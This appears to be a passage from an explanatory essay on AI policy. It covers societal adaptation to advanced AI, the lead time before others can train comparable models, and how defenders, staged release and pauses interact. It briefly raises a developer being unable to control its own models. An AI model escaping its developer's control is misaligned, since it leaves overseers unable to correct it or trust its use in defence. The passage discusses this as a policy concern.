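If a capability will spread anyway, preparations have to be finished before it does. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that governments rely too much on controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them. As training gets cheaper, rules that apply above a fixed level of capability cover smaller and smaller developers, and may eventually cover private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider such broad coverage impractical and undesirable. They want governments to put more effort into adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from a capability that is already available.

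Their example of a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid shows three stages at which adaptation can help. Better detection of intruders and international agreements on prosecution make an attempt less likely. If someone tries anyway, operators who have already used AI to find and fix flaws in their software are harder to attack. If the attack succeeds, backup power keeps hospitals running while engineers restore the grid.

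Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing the risk, choosing a response and putting it in place. To be ready before a class of actor can train the model, society needs

time to recognise the risk + time to choose a response + time to put it in place ≤ lead time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers need six months to recognise a capability, a government needs a year and a half to choose a response, and hospitals need three years to install equipment. Together these steps take five years, which is less than the university's lead time for a $1.5 billion model but more than the firm's 3.8 years. The government would have to act faster or restrict the capability in the meantime.

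Bernardi and colleagues do not estimate how long adaptation to AI would take, but they compare it to the response to smoking. Governments took decades to act after the dangers of smoking were widely understood, which is longer than any lead time in the table. Some of the work of adapting therefore has to begin before the capability exists. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, did this by funding work to protect infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws had spread.

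Staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first and to others later, can also keep the developer from ending the lead time early by publishing a model before defenders have finished their work. It cannot delay the year in which outsiders can afford their own training run.

### What better models can do for defenders

Pilz and colleagues think defending with the leaders' stronger models, which Bernardi and colleagues also recommend, works best against individuals, whose models are furthest behind. An authoritarian state or a reckless company can train a model much closer to the frontier. In the table, a state with $100 million can match a $1.5 billion model in about two years, so defenders have far less time to prepare for a state than for an individual.

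If performance nears a ceiling, defenders may not have a better model than attackers. They could still run many more copies of the same model, which helps with work such as searching millions of lines of code. Running more copies may help less against biological weapons, but controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA don't depend on having a better model.

Defenders also need permission to use their tools. A system that protects a network may need access to sensitive data and the authority to act without human approval, and one that looks for AI-driven manipulation may have to read private messages. Pilz and colleagues note that companies may not build such tools unprompted, so governments may have to pay for them and write rules that protect privacy. These steps could take up much of the lead time.

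Gundlach and colleagues suggest that faster investment by a safety-minded organisation could help, because a larger lead would give it more time to study powerful models before they became common. They add that the same period lets a small group accumulate power. The lead would also do little good if the organisation could not control its own models, since it could not safely use them for defence.

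A pause by the leading developers might then be necessary, but it would use up the lead time, because their models would stop improving while the cost of matching them kept falling. At Scharre's rates, a $1.5 billion model would cost about $107 million to match two years into a pause, and the defenders would still have no stronger model.
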